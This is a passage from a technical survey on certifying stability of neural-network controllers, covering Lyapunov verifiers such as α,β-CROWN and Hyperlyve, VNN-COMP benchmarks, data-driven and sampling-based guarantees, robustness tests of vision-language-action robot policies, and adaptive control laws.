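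In continuous time, the condition uses the rate of change of V along the trajectory instead of its change over one step. A continuous trajectory can leave the box only through a face, so the verifier checks that the velocity never points outwards on the part of each face inside the contour. Li and colleagues also turn contraction, the exponential form of incremental stability, into an inequality of this kind. The inequality compares the next states from x and from a nearby state x + δ, which doubles the number of variables in the box.

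### Why passing at sampled points is not a proof

Suppose an engineer tests the running example at 2,801 states, spaced 0.001 apart from −1.4 to 1.4. The controller is u = −x plus a narrow spike:

2600 [r(x − 1.3) − 2r(x − 1.3005) + r(x − 1.301)]

Here r is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Three such neurons are enough to make the spike. The spike is zero at every test point, so all 2,801 tests pass. At x = 1.3005 it cancels almost all of the control input. The state jumps to 1.56 and diverges, because it cannot return once it passes 1.5.

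Samples can prove that V decreases throughout an interval if one also knows how fast the decrease can change between them. Without the spike, the decrease is at least 0.055 for every x from 0.3 to 1.4 and changes by at most 0.52 per unit of x, so six samples spaced 0.2 apart are enough to prove it for the whole interval. With the spike, the rate of change is in the thousands. More state variables make sampling impractical even for smooth controllers, since a grid with 2,000 points along each of six dimensions has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ points.

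### States near the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V(x) and V(g(x)) are both zero, so the decrease is zero and no verifier can show that it is positive. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately also fails on boxes that touch the equilibrium. In the running example, for x between 0 and h, V(x) is at least 0 and V(g(x)) = (0.2x)² is at most 0.04h², so the lower bound on the decrease is −0.04h². Halving h brings this bound four times closer to zero but never makes it positive, so the splitting would go on forever.

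Li and colleagues' published code handles this by tolerating a violation of up to 10⁻⁶, which slightly weakens the conclusion. If V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + 10⁻⁶, V is guaranteed to fall only to about 10⁻⁶/κ. For V = x² and κ = 0.1, the state ends up within 0.0032 of the equilibrium but may not converge to it.

Other verifiers leave out a small neighbourhood, or hole, around the equilibrium, and the proof has to show that trajectories enter the hole and stay in or near it. A claim of asymptotic stability also requires a separate proof of convergence inside the hole, however small it is. One way is to combine the eigenvalue test for the linearised loop with a bound on the loop's nonlinear part. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out states within 10⁻⁶ of zero, and put the hole's radius at about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and 10⁻² for LyZNet. A hole of 0.01 radians in a drone's tilt would hardly matter to most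 operators.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds the inequality

α,β-CROWN is a general verifier for neural networks, and Li and colleagues explain how to apply it to control. It begins with a computation graph, which breaks the expression V(x) − V(g(x)) into elementary operations such as additions, products, sines and activation functions. Each operation is a node that takes its inputs from earlier nodes. The controller, the plant's physics and V all sit in the same graph, so the verifier analyses the closed loop as a whole.

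Next, the verifier encloses each operation between two linear functions over the range of inputs it can receive. The enclosure is exact for additions and for multiplications by a constant. For a ReLU whose input z runs from a negative value l to a positive value m, the upper line is m(z − l)/(m − l), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. Tangents and chords enclose a sine, and planes enclose a product of two variables.

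The verifier then works backwards from the output. It replaces each operation by its lower line if the operation enters with a positive coefficient, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. When only the state remains, the result has the form

V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ a·x + c

where a is a vector and c a number. A linear function takes its smallest value over a box at a corner, and the signs in a show which corner. If that value is positive, V decreases everywhere in the box. The calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient. Unlike the crudest bounds, it keeps track of how the terms depend on each other.

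If the bound is negative, the verifier splits the box, as in certified training. It can cut the longest side, or the side whose length times the matching entry of a is largest in absolute value. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The exempting condition V(x) ≥ ρ is easy to include, since each box needs a positive bound for only one of the alternatives.

The verifier runs a gradient search for counterexamples before and during the splitting, so it can return a proof, a state that violates the inequality, or no decision if time runs out.

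### One round by hand

For x from 0.3 to 1.4, the actuator in the running example is at its limit and g(x) = 1.2x − 0.3. The decrease in V is

x² − (1.2x − 0.3)² = −0.44x² + 0.72x − 0.09

Its smallest value on this interval is 0.056, at x = 1.4, so the inequality is true. The crudest method bounds the terms separately. Over the whole interval, −0.44x² is at least −0.862 and 0.72x is at least 0.216, which gives a lower bound of −0.736 on the sum. Repeated halving towards the left end gives:

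| Interval for x | Lower bound on the decrease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.4 | −0.736 | Split |
| 0.3 to 0.85 | −0.192 | Split |
| 0.3 to 0.575 | −0.019 | Split |
| 0.3 to 0.4375 | 0.042 | Proved |

The method handles the remaining intervals the same way. It checks 15 in total, and the eight that pass cover the whole range from 0.3 to 1.4.

Linear bounds need only two pieces, even without the algebra that simplified the expression. On the right half, x runs from 0.85 to 1.4 and the next state y = 1.2x − 0.3 runs from 0.72 to 1.38. The chord of −y² between those ends lies below the curve:

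−y² ≥ −2.1y + 0.9936 = −2.52x + 1.6236

Any tangent to x² also lies below its curve. The tangent at the midpoint, 1.125, gives x² ≥ 2.25x − 1.2656. The sum of the two bounds is −0.27x + 0.358, which is −0.02 at x = 1.4, so the piece is undecided. The tangent at 1.26 gives x² ≥ 2.52x − 1.5876. With this bound, the x terms cancel, and the decrease is at least 0.036 over the whole piece. On the left half, the midpoint tangent gives a lower bound of 0.011, which is enough.

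Any tangent gives a valid bound, so the choice affects only how tight the bound is. The α in the verifier's name refers to tuning such choices by gradient ascent. The β refers to a method for splitting on individual neurons instead of on the state. Splitting on neurons helps with a box that contains x = 0.3, where the input limit puts a kink in the controller, because the loop is linear both when the limit is active and when it is not.

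### Other solvers

| Method | What it accepts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | Nearly any nonlinear formula | Time grows quickly with the number of state variables |
| Mixed-integer programming | Networks and plants made of linear pieces | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n undecided neurons |
| Sum-of-squares methods | Polynomials | Other functions need a polynomial substitute |
| Linear bounds with splitting | Any graph of supported operations | The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables |
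| Region enumeration | A ReLU network as V, with a smooth closed loop | The number of regions |

A satisfiability solver searches for a state that violates the inequality and proves stability by showing that none exists. FOSSIL and LyZNet both use a solver called dReal. Yarbrough and colleagues timed the two tools on models of an epidemic spreading through a network, allowing an hour for training and proof together. LyZNet took 150 seconds with three state variables and ran out of time with four. FOSSIL took about 11 minutes with seven variables, where one run in five failed, and ran out of time with eight. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that such solvers certify a smaller region than the one the trained V describes.

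Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU by linear inequalities and a yes-or-no variable that records whether the neuron is active. The description is exact, but Li and colleagues consider the method practical only for fairly shallow networks.

Sum-of-squares methods try to write the decrease in V as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. Finding such a form is a convex optimisation problem. Activation functions such as tanh are not polynomials, and Harting and colleagues note that replacing them enlarges the problem and can make the result more conservative. A polynomial V may also not exist. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that the two-variable system above has no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane, although every trajectory converges. Requiring V to be a polynomial is less restrictive on a bounded box. FOSSIL, which uses a polynomial V, succeeded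 in 12 seconds on the box from −10 to 10, but timed out when the range of x₁ was ten times as wide.

### Hyperlyve: checking region by region

The Hyperlyve verifier, which Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, requires V to be a ReLU network. The boundaries where neurons switch on or off divide the state space into convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, V is linear apart from a constant, which simplifies both parts of the proof. The smallest value of V over a region occurs at a corner, so checking that V is positive at the corners is enough. The gradient of V is constant in each region, so only the plant and controller still need bounds. The controller can use other activation functions because it is part of the closed-loop equations, not of V.

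To find the regions, the software starts in one of them and crosses its sides into the neighbours. The neurons in the next layer then subdivide each region separately, so many processors can work in parallel. Yarbrough and colleagues compared the resulting checks with two general verifiers on the same valid Lyapunov functions, with a limit of one hour:

| Closed loop | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
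|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 15 s | 7 s | 7 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 33 s | 8 s | 12 s |
| Two-joint robot arm with neural controller | 4 | Over 1 h | Over 1 h | 143 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 140 s | Over 1 h | 3 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | Over 1 h | Over 1 h | 3 s |

The two general verifiers used a graphics processor and Hyperlyve did not, but the functions came from Hyperlyve's own training loop, and their form suits its method. Bounds and splitting verified a six-variable quadrotor in under a minute, using smooth functions that certified training had made easy to verify. In the table, only the pendulum and the arm have neural controllers. For the arm, which had to stay within 22.5° of its resting position, training and proof together took 53 minutes.

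The effort of checking stability depends more on the number of regions than on the number of state variables. The ten-variable epidemic model needed only 107 regions, while the four-variable arm needed 3,010. In a separate test without stability checks, Hyperlyve took 16 minutes to list 6.4 million regions of an eight-input network. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which means that a given violation can be confirmed quickly but no known method can rule out violations quickly in every case.

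Yarbrough and colleagues describe their result as certifying the whole box, but they do not check that trajectories stay in it. Their conditions establish a region of attraction only inside the largest contour of V that fits in the box, so the region's size is not directly comparable with the box's.

They also argue that checking the inside of each region is enough. They reason that if V stayed constant along a boundary, a trajectory circling there would have to turn sharp corners, which smooth equations do not allow. This argument works for two or three state variables, but with four or more, a smooth loop can lie entirely within a single boundary. The software's certificates avoid the problem because the bounds it computes are also negative on the boundaries.

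### The verification competition

Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all entries on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its developers had added a step that discards parts of a box already known to satisfy the condition, which they said cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions.

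*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which tools must prove that a Lyapunov function V decreases for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each of the 80 instances covers a random ring between two contours of V, which leaves out the equilibrium. The time limits total 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per instance. The controller and V come from certified training. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so that tools without support for sines and cosines can enter. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximating network, not to the equations themselves.

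A related benchmark shows how much splitting contributes. It has 12 instances built from nine control tasks with two to six state variables. A tool must decide whether a learned certificate keeps the state within its constraints for every state in a box. Half of the certificates are valid. The table gives results for five of the 13 tools and their totals for the competition's main track.

| Tool | Control certificates decided, of 12 | All instances decided, of 3,373 | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
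|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 12 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 11 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 12 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 6 | 1,551 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN but never splits the problem into smaller cases. It found a counterexample for each of the six invalid certificates but could not prove any of the six valid ones.

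As the last column shows, a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Some entries do not aim at proof. SobolBox, for example, accepts a property when sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The coding agent Claude Code did most of the work on Vibecheck, which came second, over two months. The organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, and eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

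### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only to the equations in the graph. If b is 0.9 in the running example instead of 1, the region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 1.35. A trajectory starting at x = 1.39 then diverges, even though the proof for b = 1 is correct and covers that starting point. To account for uncertainty in b, the designer can treat it as another coordinate of the box. The region |x| < 1.4 still passes for b between 0.95 and 1.05, but narrowly, since the next state can reach 1.395 from the edge. The proof still doesn't cover errors in the form of the equations. Learned plant models need particular care because, as Harting and colleagues point out, a network trained on data from a stable system may not be stable itself, and a stable network is poor evidence that the system is stable.

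Disturbances can enter the proof as well. Li and colleagues replace the decrease condition with

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, the state stays within the contour V = ρ. A larger certified region tolerates smaller disturbances here. With the input limit, gusts of up to 0.1 cannot push the state out of |x| ≤ 1, but the region |x| ≤ 1.4 withstands gusts of only 0.02.

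The conditions above also assume that the controller receives the exact state. If every measurement in the running example can be off by 0.1, the state may stay up to 0.125 from zero. Cameras are harder to include because no equation gives the image a camera will record in a given state. One VNN-COMP benchmark, a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, uses a second network to generate an image from the aircraft's position and heading. A proof then covers only the images this second network can generate.

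The proof for k = 1 also does not cover the one-step delay, which makes the same loop oscillate forever, as shown earlier. The designer can include the delay by adding the previous measurement to the state, but this increases the number of dimensions.

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers and controllers round their numbers. Rounding errors near 10⁻⁷ are harmless where V falls by 0.05, but they can matter close to the equilibrium, where the decrease approaches zero. Two programs can also compute different outputs for the same network and input because they carry out the operations in a different order, so the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 fixed one program and version for checking counterexamples. They also created a separate category for counterexamples that violate the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. PyRAT's developers claim protection against rounding errors when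 the tool runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics processor.

Finally, a proof holds for one set of weights. In the running example, treating k as an extra coordinate could let one proof cover a range of gains, but a network with thousands of weights would need thousands of extra coordinates, far too many to split. The latest version of the verifier NNV can analyse perturbed weights, but a training update may exceed the perturbations the engineer allowed for. For the smaller systems in this section, a new proof takes seconds or minutes, so an engineer can run one before installing an occasional update. A controller that adapts at every control step changes its weights before a new proof can finish.

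## What can data and tests establish when the system has no known model?

The proofs in the previous section start from the plant's equations. Engineers without those equations must rely on recordings and test runs. The strength of their conclusions depends on what else they know. They can build a proof from a recording if they know the form of the equations and a bound on the noise. Randomly sampled runs support claims that hold with a stated probability. Ordinary tests show how the loop behaved under the tested conditions, for as long as the runs lasted.

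### Recordings in place of a model

Suppose we know that the plant in the running example is linear, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ, but we know neither a nor b. Two recorded steps without noise are enough to design a controller:

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | −1 | 0.44 |

Any weighted sum of the rows in a linear plant's recording is another step that the plant could take. To test u = −x, we need weights that produce a state of 1 and an input of −1. The weights −0.2 and 1 do this, and applying them to the recorded next states gives −0.24 + 0.44 = 0.2. This shows, without working out a or b, that the controller multiplies the state by 0.2 at each step.

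Schoellig and colleagues give the general method, called direct data-driven control. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X, the inputs in U and the next states in X⁺. A solver searches for a matrix of weights Θ that makes P = XΘ symmetric and the block matrix

[ P, X⁺Θ ; (X⁺Θ)ᵀ, P ]

positive definite. The controller is then u = Kx with K = UΘP⁻¹. Since X⁺Θ equals (A + BK)P, where A and B are the unknown plant matrices, the condition is a Lyapunov inequality for the closed loop. Every stabilising K corresponds to some Θ that meets it.

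The method requires the matrix formed by stacking U on X to have rank nᵤ + nₓ, the number of inputs plus the number of state variables. This means that no input or state variable may be a fixed linear combination of the others throughout the recording. Data from a machine running under its own linear controller fail this test. With u = −x, for example, the data fit any plant with a − b = 0.2. They show that k = 1 stabilises the plant, but not what any other gain would do. A sufficiently varied input guarantees the required rank if the plant is controllable, meaning that inputs can steer it to any state.

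Recordings can also replace the model in predictive control, where the controller plans a short trajectory at every step and applies only the first input. Schoellig and colleagues simulated a car that had to reach a goal using only position measurements. With far fewer than 51 recorded steps, the planning problem had no solution. With 51 steps, the theoretical minimum, the car behaved as it did under a controller with the exact model, and more data did not improve the result. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, the controller needed more data and still left an error.

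### Noise and missing terms

With noise, many plants fit the same data, and the controller has to stabilise all of them. Suppose a disturbance of at most 0.05 affects each recorded next state. The factor computed above can then be wrong by 0.05 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.06, so the true factor lies between 0.14 and 0.26. If the second input had been only −0.1, the weights would have been −11 and 10, and the error could have reached 1.05. With a computed factor of 0.2, the true factor could then lie anywhere from −0.85 to 1.25, so the data wouldn't rule out instability. The inputs must be large compared with the noise, but large inputs may be unacceptable on a machine that can tip over.

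The assumed form of the equations can also be wrong. In the running example, recordings with inputs below 0.3 would never show the input limit, yet they could satisfy the rank condition and lead to a proof that k = 1 works from every starting state. With the limit, the loop returns only from |x| < 1.5.

### A neural controller for a levitated iron ball

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) extends data-driven design to nonlinear plants and neural controllers. The method is indirect, meaning that it estimates a model before designing the controller. The designer lists functions that may appear in the plant's equations, such as products and squares of state variables, and the data determine their coefficients. The rank condition now applies to the recorded values of these functions, so there must be at least as many samples as functions. The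 list may include extra functions, but it must include every function that appears in the plant's equations.

One of the plants that Hu and colleagues simulate is an electromagnet that holds an iron ball in the air, 7 mm away. Without control, the ball falls or hits the magnet. The state consists of the magnetic flux, the gap and the ball's momentum, and the input is the coil voltage. With six functions and 50 noise-free samples, the method recovers the coefficients exactly. Each sample includes the state's rate of change, which an engineer with a real magnet would have to estimate. The design also assumes a known equilibrium, which Hu and colleagues calculate from the physical parameters that the data are supposed to replace.

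They then trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, each with one hidden layer of 80 neurons. The controller's output layer keeps the voltage within 2 volts of its steady value. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for all gaps between 5.5 and 8.5 mm, with similar limits on flux and momentum, except in a small region around the equilibrium. The certified region of attraction is the set V ≤ 2.06, which lies within these limits. V also decreases at states outside this set, so the true region of attraction may be larger.

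Inside the hole, the proof uses the linearised loop and a bound on the loop's second derivatives. In units where the box extends from −1 to 1, the hole has a radius of 0.04, and the argument works for radii up to 0.062. But Hu and colleagues obtained the derivative bound by sampling many states and taking the largest value, so a state they did not sample could exceed it. They also sampled only inside the hole, while the argument needs the bound to hold farther out as well. A verified bound over a larger ball would fix both problems.

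To account for noise in the data, the method assumes a limit on the total size of the errors and requires the Lyapunov condition to hold for every set of coefficients consistent with that limit. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated inverted pendulum, with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate of change. dReal certified the condition for all these sets of coefficients at once, outside an excluded region. More samples made certification harder, because the worst-case limit on total error grows with the number of samples and does not account for errors that average out. The method still succeeded with 1,000 samples.

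### L-REINFORCE: confidence from sampled trajectories

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to do without both a model and a list of functions. Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, runs the current policy M times from random starting states, for T steps each. It then averages the following quantity over all MT steps:

L(next s) − L(s) + α₃c(s)

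Here s is the state, L is a learned Lyapunov function, c is the squared distance from the equilibrium, capped at a value C, and α₃ is a positive constant. If the average is at most −ε and T is large enough, their theorem states that the expected squared distance tends to zero, with probability at least

1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂]²)

The constants b₁ and b₂ depend on C, α₃ and the size of L. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles, and the user must assume its value. More trajectories reduce the sampling error. Doubling M squares the probability of being misled, so 90% confidence would become 99%. Longer trajectories reduce the difference between finite runs and long-run behaviour.

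The probability refers to the random draw of the M trajectories. The closed loop is either stable or not, and the formula is meant to limit how often an unlucky draw lets an unstable loop pass the test. The formula does not give the share of starting states that return, or the chance that a particular run succeeds.

However, the theorem's conditions contradict each other. Along one trajectory, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its initial value. L is never negative and never exceeds α₂C for some constant α₂, so the average cannot fall below −α₂C/T, and ε is at most α₂C/T. The theorem also requires

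T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C

The limit on ε makes b₁/ε larger than T, and the exponent is greater than 1, so T would have to be larger than itself. With the experiment's setting of ε = 0.0001, each trajectory would need at least 150,000 steps, but Han and colleagues used 250.

Adjusting the constants cannot fix this. In the long run the changes in L cancel, so the condition requires the average of c to be exactly zero. A finite sample can show that an average is small, but not that it is zero. The algorithm also keeps updating the policy until the check passes, and each repetition is another chance to pass by luck, so a valid test would need new trajectories after training.

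Sampled runs do support a weaker claim about the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a capped distance after 250 steps. With 20 new runs, Hoeffding's inequality, which Han and colleagues use in their proof, gives 95% confidence that the expected value is at most 0.27 above the observed average. This bound needs no model, but it applies only to the tested time and distribution of starting states.

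The experiment used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 20 trajectories per update. L-REINFORCE brought the cart and pole to rest from the starting positions shown. With the standard algorithm, REINFORCE, the cart's position didn't settle and the pole oscillated. The two algorithms follow nearly the same gradient, but L-REINFORCE adds a term for the final state, built from a network that predicts future costs. This term discourages policies that look good only until the episode ends, which was the problem in the peg-pressing task. The result covers one task and doesn't depend on the theorem.

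### SCORE: estimating the worst case from extremes

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses statistics when a plant has too many state variables for a solver. The method still needs the plant's equations, or a simulator that supplies the same derivatives. The user provides a function V, a candidate region V ≤ ρ, and a separate proof for a small set around the equilibrium. If the largest rate of change of V over the rest of the region is negative, the whole region belongs to the region of attraction.

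SCORE estimates this largest value as follows:

1. Many random searches start across the region and move towards states where V falls more slowly or rises, with noise added to each step.
2. The software divides the searches into blocks and keeps the highest final value in each.
3. It fits an extreme-value distribution to these block maxima. This family of distributions describes the largest of many random values, and here it has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the true maximum.
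4. It resamples the block maxima and refits the distribution many times to get an upper confidence bound. The region passes if this bound is negative and the distribution fits the data.

A confidence level of 99% means that, over repeated random searches, the bound should lie above the true maximum at least 99% of the time. It does not mean that 99% of starting states return. The level depends on the searches having run long enough to reach their long-run distribution, which Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge they cannot verify in general. Every search could miss a narrow spike like the one in the previous section, and the maxima they do find might still fit the distribution well. Finding the largest acceptable ρ takes repeated tests, and ten tests with a 1% error rate each could have a combined error rate of up to 10%.

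Zanotta and colleagues tested SCORE on a two-variable oscillator whose true region of attraction is known. A sum-of-squares proof certified 95% of that region. SCORE certified 83% using the same V at 99% confidence, and 37% using its own simpler V. SCORE also finished within the ten-minute limit on a linear system with 500 state variables, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. The sum-of-squares method stopped at 20 variables, and the best neural method with a solver stopped at 10.

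These percentages are nominal error rates. Zanotta and colleagues did not measure how often SCORE accepts an invalid region, which would require many trials on regions known to be invalid. The 500-variable test shows that the computation scales, but that system is linear, so its eigenvalues already determine whether it is stable. High dimensions also make the estimate sensitive to small errors in the fitted shape parameter. If V's rate of change has an ordinary smooth peak, their theory gives a shape parameter of −0.004, which puts the upper end of the fitted distribution 250 scale units above its location. An estimate of −0.008 would halve that distance.

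### What test runs can establish

One diverging run disproves stability from its starting state, but successful runs provide only statistical evidence of stability. If n independent runs all succeed, the probability of failure per run is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

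These figures apply only to the distribution of conditions in the test. In the earlier example, one plant in 10,000 had b = 2 and was unstable with k = 1.15. A thousand random runs have a 90% chance of missing such a plant, and it takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including one. A parameter sweep, which tests chosen values, would find the instability quickly if b = 2 were one of them. A sweep alone, like the sampled states in the previous section, proves nothing about the values between those tested.

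A high average reward is weaker evidence than a count of failures. If each run scores from 0 (failure) to 100 (perfect), a policy could average 99 by scoring 99 every time or by failing in 1% of runs and scoring 100 in the rest.

Finite runs also cannot establish behaviour over unlimited time. A thousand hours without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as one every 330 hours, or about 26 a year. This calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but wear can raise it. Long runs are still useful because they reveal drift too slow to show up in short ones, but a claim based on them should state how long they lasted.

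### Camera-driven robots on changed hardware

Nearly all the evidence about large robot policies driven by camera images comes from testing. These policies include vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motions for a robot. No known equation predicts the images that will follow, and a task such as putting a bowl on a plate has no obvious equilibrium. Most tests count how often the robot completes its task. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) argues that this count can miss changes in behaviour such as jerky motion. A robot may complete its task even though it oscillates. It may also fail despite moving smoothly, because it picked up the wrong object.

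In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 881,500 simulated episodes with nine policies, keeping the tasks fixed and changing the robot's hardware or setup. Average success fell from 93% on the original robot to 77% at the middle level of change and 51% at the highest. The table shows results for three changes that don't directly alter the camera image, averaged over five levels of severity.

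| Policy | Original robot | Motions 5–50% too strong or weak | Control rate of 5–100 Hz instead of 20 Hz | Motions rotated by 2–25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 93% | 85% | 75% |
| X-VLA | 98% | 97% | 56% | 97% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 91% | 66% | 67% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97% | 88% | 42% | 78% |

The policies tolerated errors in the strength of their motions fairly well, as one would expect if each new image lets them correct the last motion. Changing the control rate harmed most of them much more. X-VLA outputs target positions instead of increments, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this lets it keep correcting the remaining error when motions are rotated. Extra training on altered images did not help with faults that are not visible to the camera.

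Cui and colleagues also compared errors given to the policy with errors given to the conventional controller that moves the arm. Errors in the arm position reported to the policy had almost no effect, but errors of 2 cm fed to the controller reduced success on one set of tasks from 96% to 47%. A VLA model's results therefore also depend on the arm's controller. All these tests changed one property at a time, so they do not cover combinations.

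Mismatches of this kind also occur on real machines. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) reports that the average normalised mismatch between commanded and executed motion was 33% on a new robot arm and 35% on a year-old one. On the new arm, a policy trained to compensate for the mismatch succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 64% of trials, while the original policy succeeded in 16%.

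Tests of changed loads and damaged joints are less common. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) includes tests with steady downward forces of 15 and 30 N, roughly the weight of 1.5 and 3 kg, on a simulated robot's hand. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) covers joints that lock, lose part of their range or gain friction. According to that paper, earlier benchmarks mostly alter images, instructions or commands.

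### Delay

VLA models are slower than ordinary controllers. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), computing one output takes 50 to 300 ms, while a robot's joints need new targets at least every 20 ms. The models therefore output 0.5 to 2 seconds of motion at a time.

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay on three policies that almost always succeed when nothing in the scene moves. With targets moving at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 ms reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one simulated task and from 86.5% to 74% on another. The robot acts on old images, and it may also pause while the model computes. If it executes five actions of 50 ms per chunk, the paper's formula gives an average image age of 200 ms per action, during which the target moves 2 cm. Computing the next chunk continuously while the robot moves reduces the average age to 125 ms but requires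 more computation.

When the scene is still and the robot pauses to compute, delay mainly lengthens the task, so tests with motionless objects can miss the problem. Wen and colleagues also observed that a policy trained on moving objects kept oscillating even when the object was at rest. This oscillation is closer to what control engineers call instability than a missed grasp is.

Delay can make real robots oscillate too. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes tests of π0.5 on a two-armed robot with 100 and 200 ms of added delay. Two versions of the controller that averaged overlapping chunks oscillated so strongly at both delays that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

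*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports 200 runs on a real arm. Delaying the images from one camera sharply reduced the success of both tested policies on a pick-and-place task. Ten runs per task and condition are enough to detect large effects like this one, but even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

### Pushes and failed grasps

If someone pushes the robot mid-chunk, only the joint controllers react until the next chunk begins, and they hold the planned positions whether or not that is appropriate. In simulated tests of a policy for handling moving objects, *DynamicVLA* (2026) reports success rates of 26.5% under disturbances, 59.5% after changes in appearance, and 65% after changes in the objects' motion.

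Training on recoveries can help. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes trials with a single brief disturbance, in which the gripper stayed open for about a second just as it should have grasped an object. A version of π0.5 trained only on successful demonstrations completed about 15% of these trials. Training that included recoveries raised this to between 37% and 43%, so most trials still failed.

A success rate does not show how quickly a robot recovers. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) defines recovery time as the time until the policy's output returns to within 1.5 standard deviations of its undisturbed course. This is closer to a measure of stability, but it tracks the policy's commands rather than the robot's motion. The median recovery time also leaves out runs that fail within half a second of the disturbance, so a policy that often fails immediately could still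 have a short median.

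## Does a system stay bounded while its controller is adapting continuously?

When a controller adapts continuously, its parameters become part of the closed loop's state, so a stability proof has to cover them as well as the plant. In ideal conditions, a single Lyapunov function can cover both. Those conditions exclude persistent disturbances and unmodelled delays, and even small amounts of both can slowly push an adapting controller towards instability.

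### The MIT rule

In the 1950s, engineers wanted autopilots that would retune themselves as an aircraft changed speed and altitude. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the best-known early method, the MIT rule, to a 1958 report by Whitaker and colleagues. A reference model computes the response the aircraft should have, and e is the difference between the actual and desired outputs. The rule changes a controller parameter θ by gradient descent on e²:

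dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ)

The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. Early adaptive systems flew before anyone had analysed their stability. In *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström call these years "the brave period" and report disasters in flight tests.

The weakness of the rule is that it treats the effect of θ on the error as immediate. Take a plant that obeys y″ + y′ + y = θr, where r is a constant command, and a reference model that is the same with θ = 1. Once the model has settled at r, the rule becomes

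dθ/dt = −γ r (y − r)

The plant needs time to respond, so θ keeps moving after it has reached the right value. For a command r, the loop is stable only if γr² is below 1. With γ = 0.5, it is stable for a command of 1, but a command of 2 produces a growing oscillation, even though the plant is stable on its own. An engineer who tuned γ using only small commands would not see this instability. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists the rule's "unpredictable failure" among the problems theorists had to explain.

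From the 1960s, researchers instead chose the adaptation law to make a Lyapunov function decrease. For the same plant, one such law is

dθ/dt = −γ r (e/2 + e′)

and the function is V = 1.5e² + ee′ + e′² + (θ − 1)²/γ. Its rate of change is −e² − e′², whatever the values of γ and r. The new law also responds to how fast the error is changing, which compensates for the plant's lag. The price is that the controller must measure that rate.

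### A law for one unknown number

The simplest adaptive loop is a continuous-time relative of the running example:

dx/dt = ax + u,  u = −kx,  dk/dt = gx²

The designer does not know the growth rate a. The gain k rises whenever the state is away from zero, at a speed set by g > 0. Choose any number k* greater than a, and let

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Then

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

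The terms that contain k cancel. V never rises, so x and k both stay bounded. The controller does not use k*, so the designer only needs to know that such a number exists.

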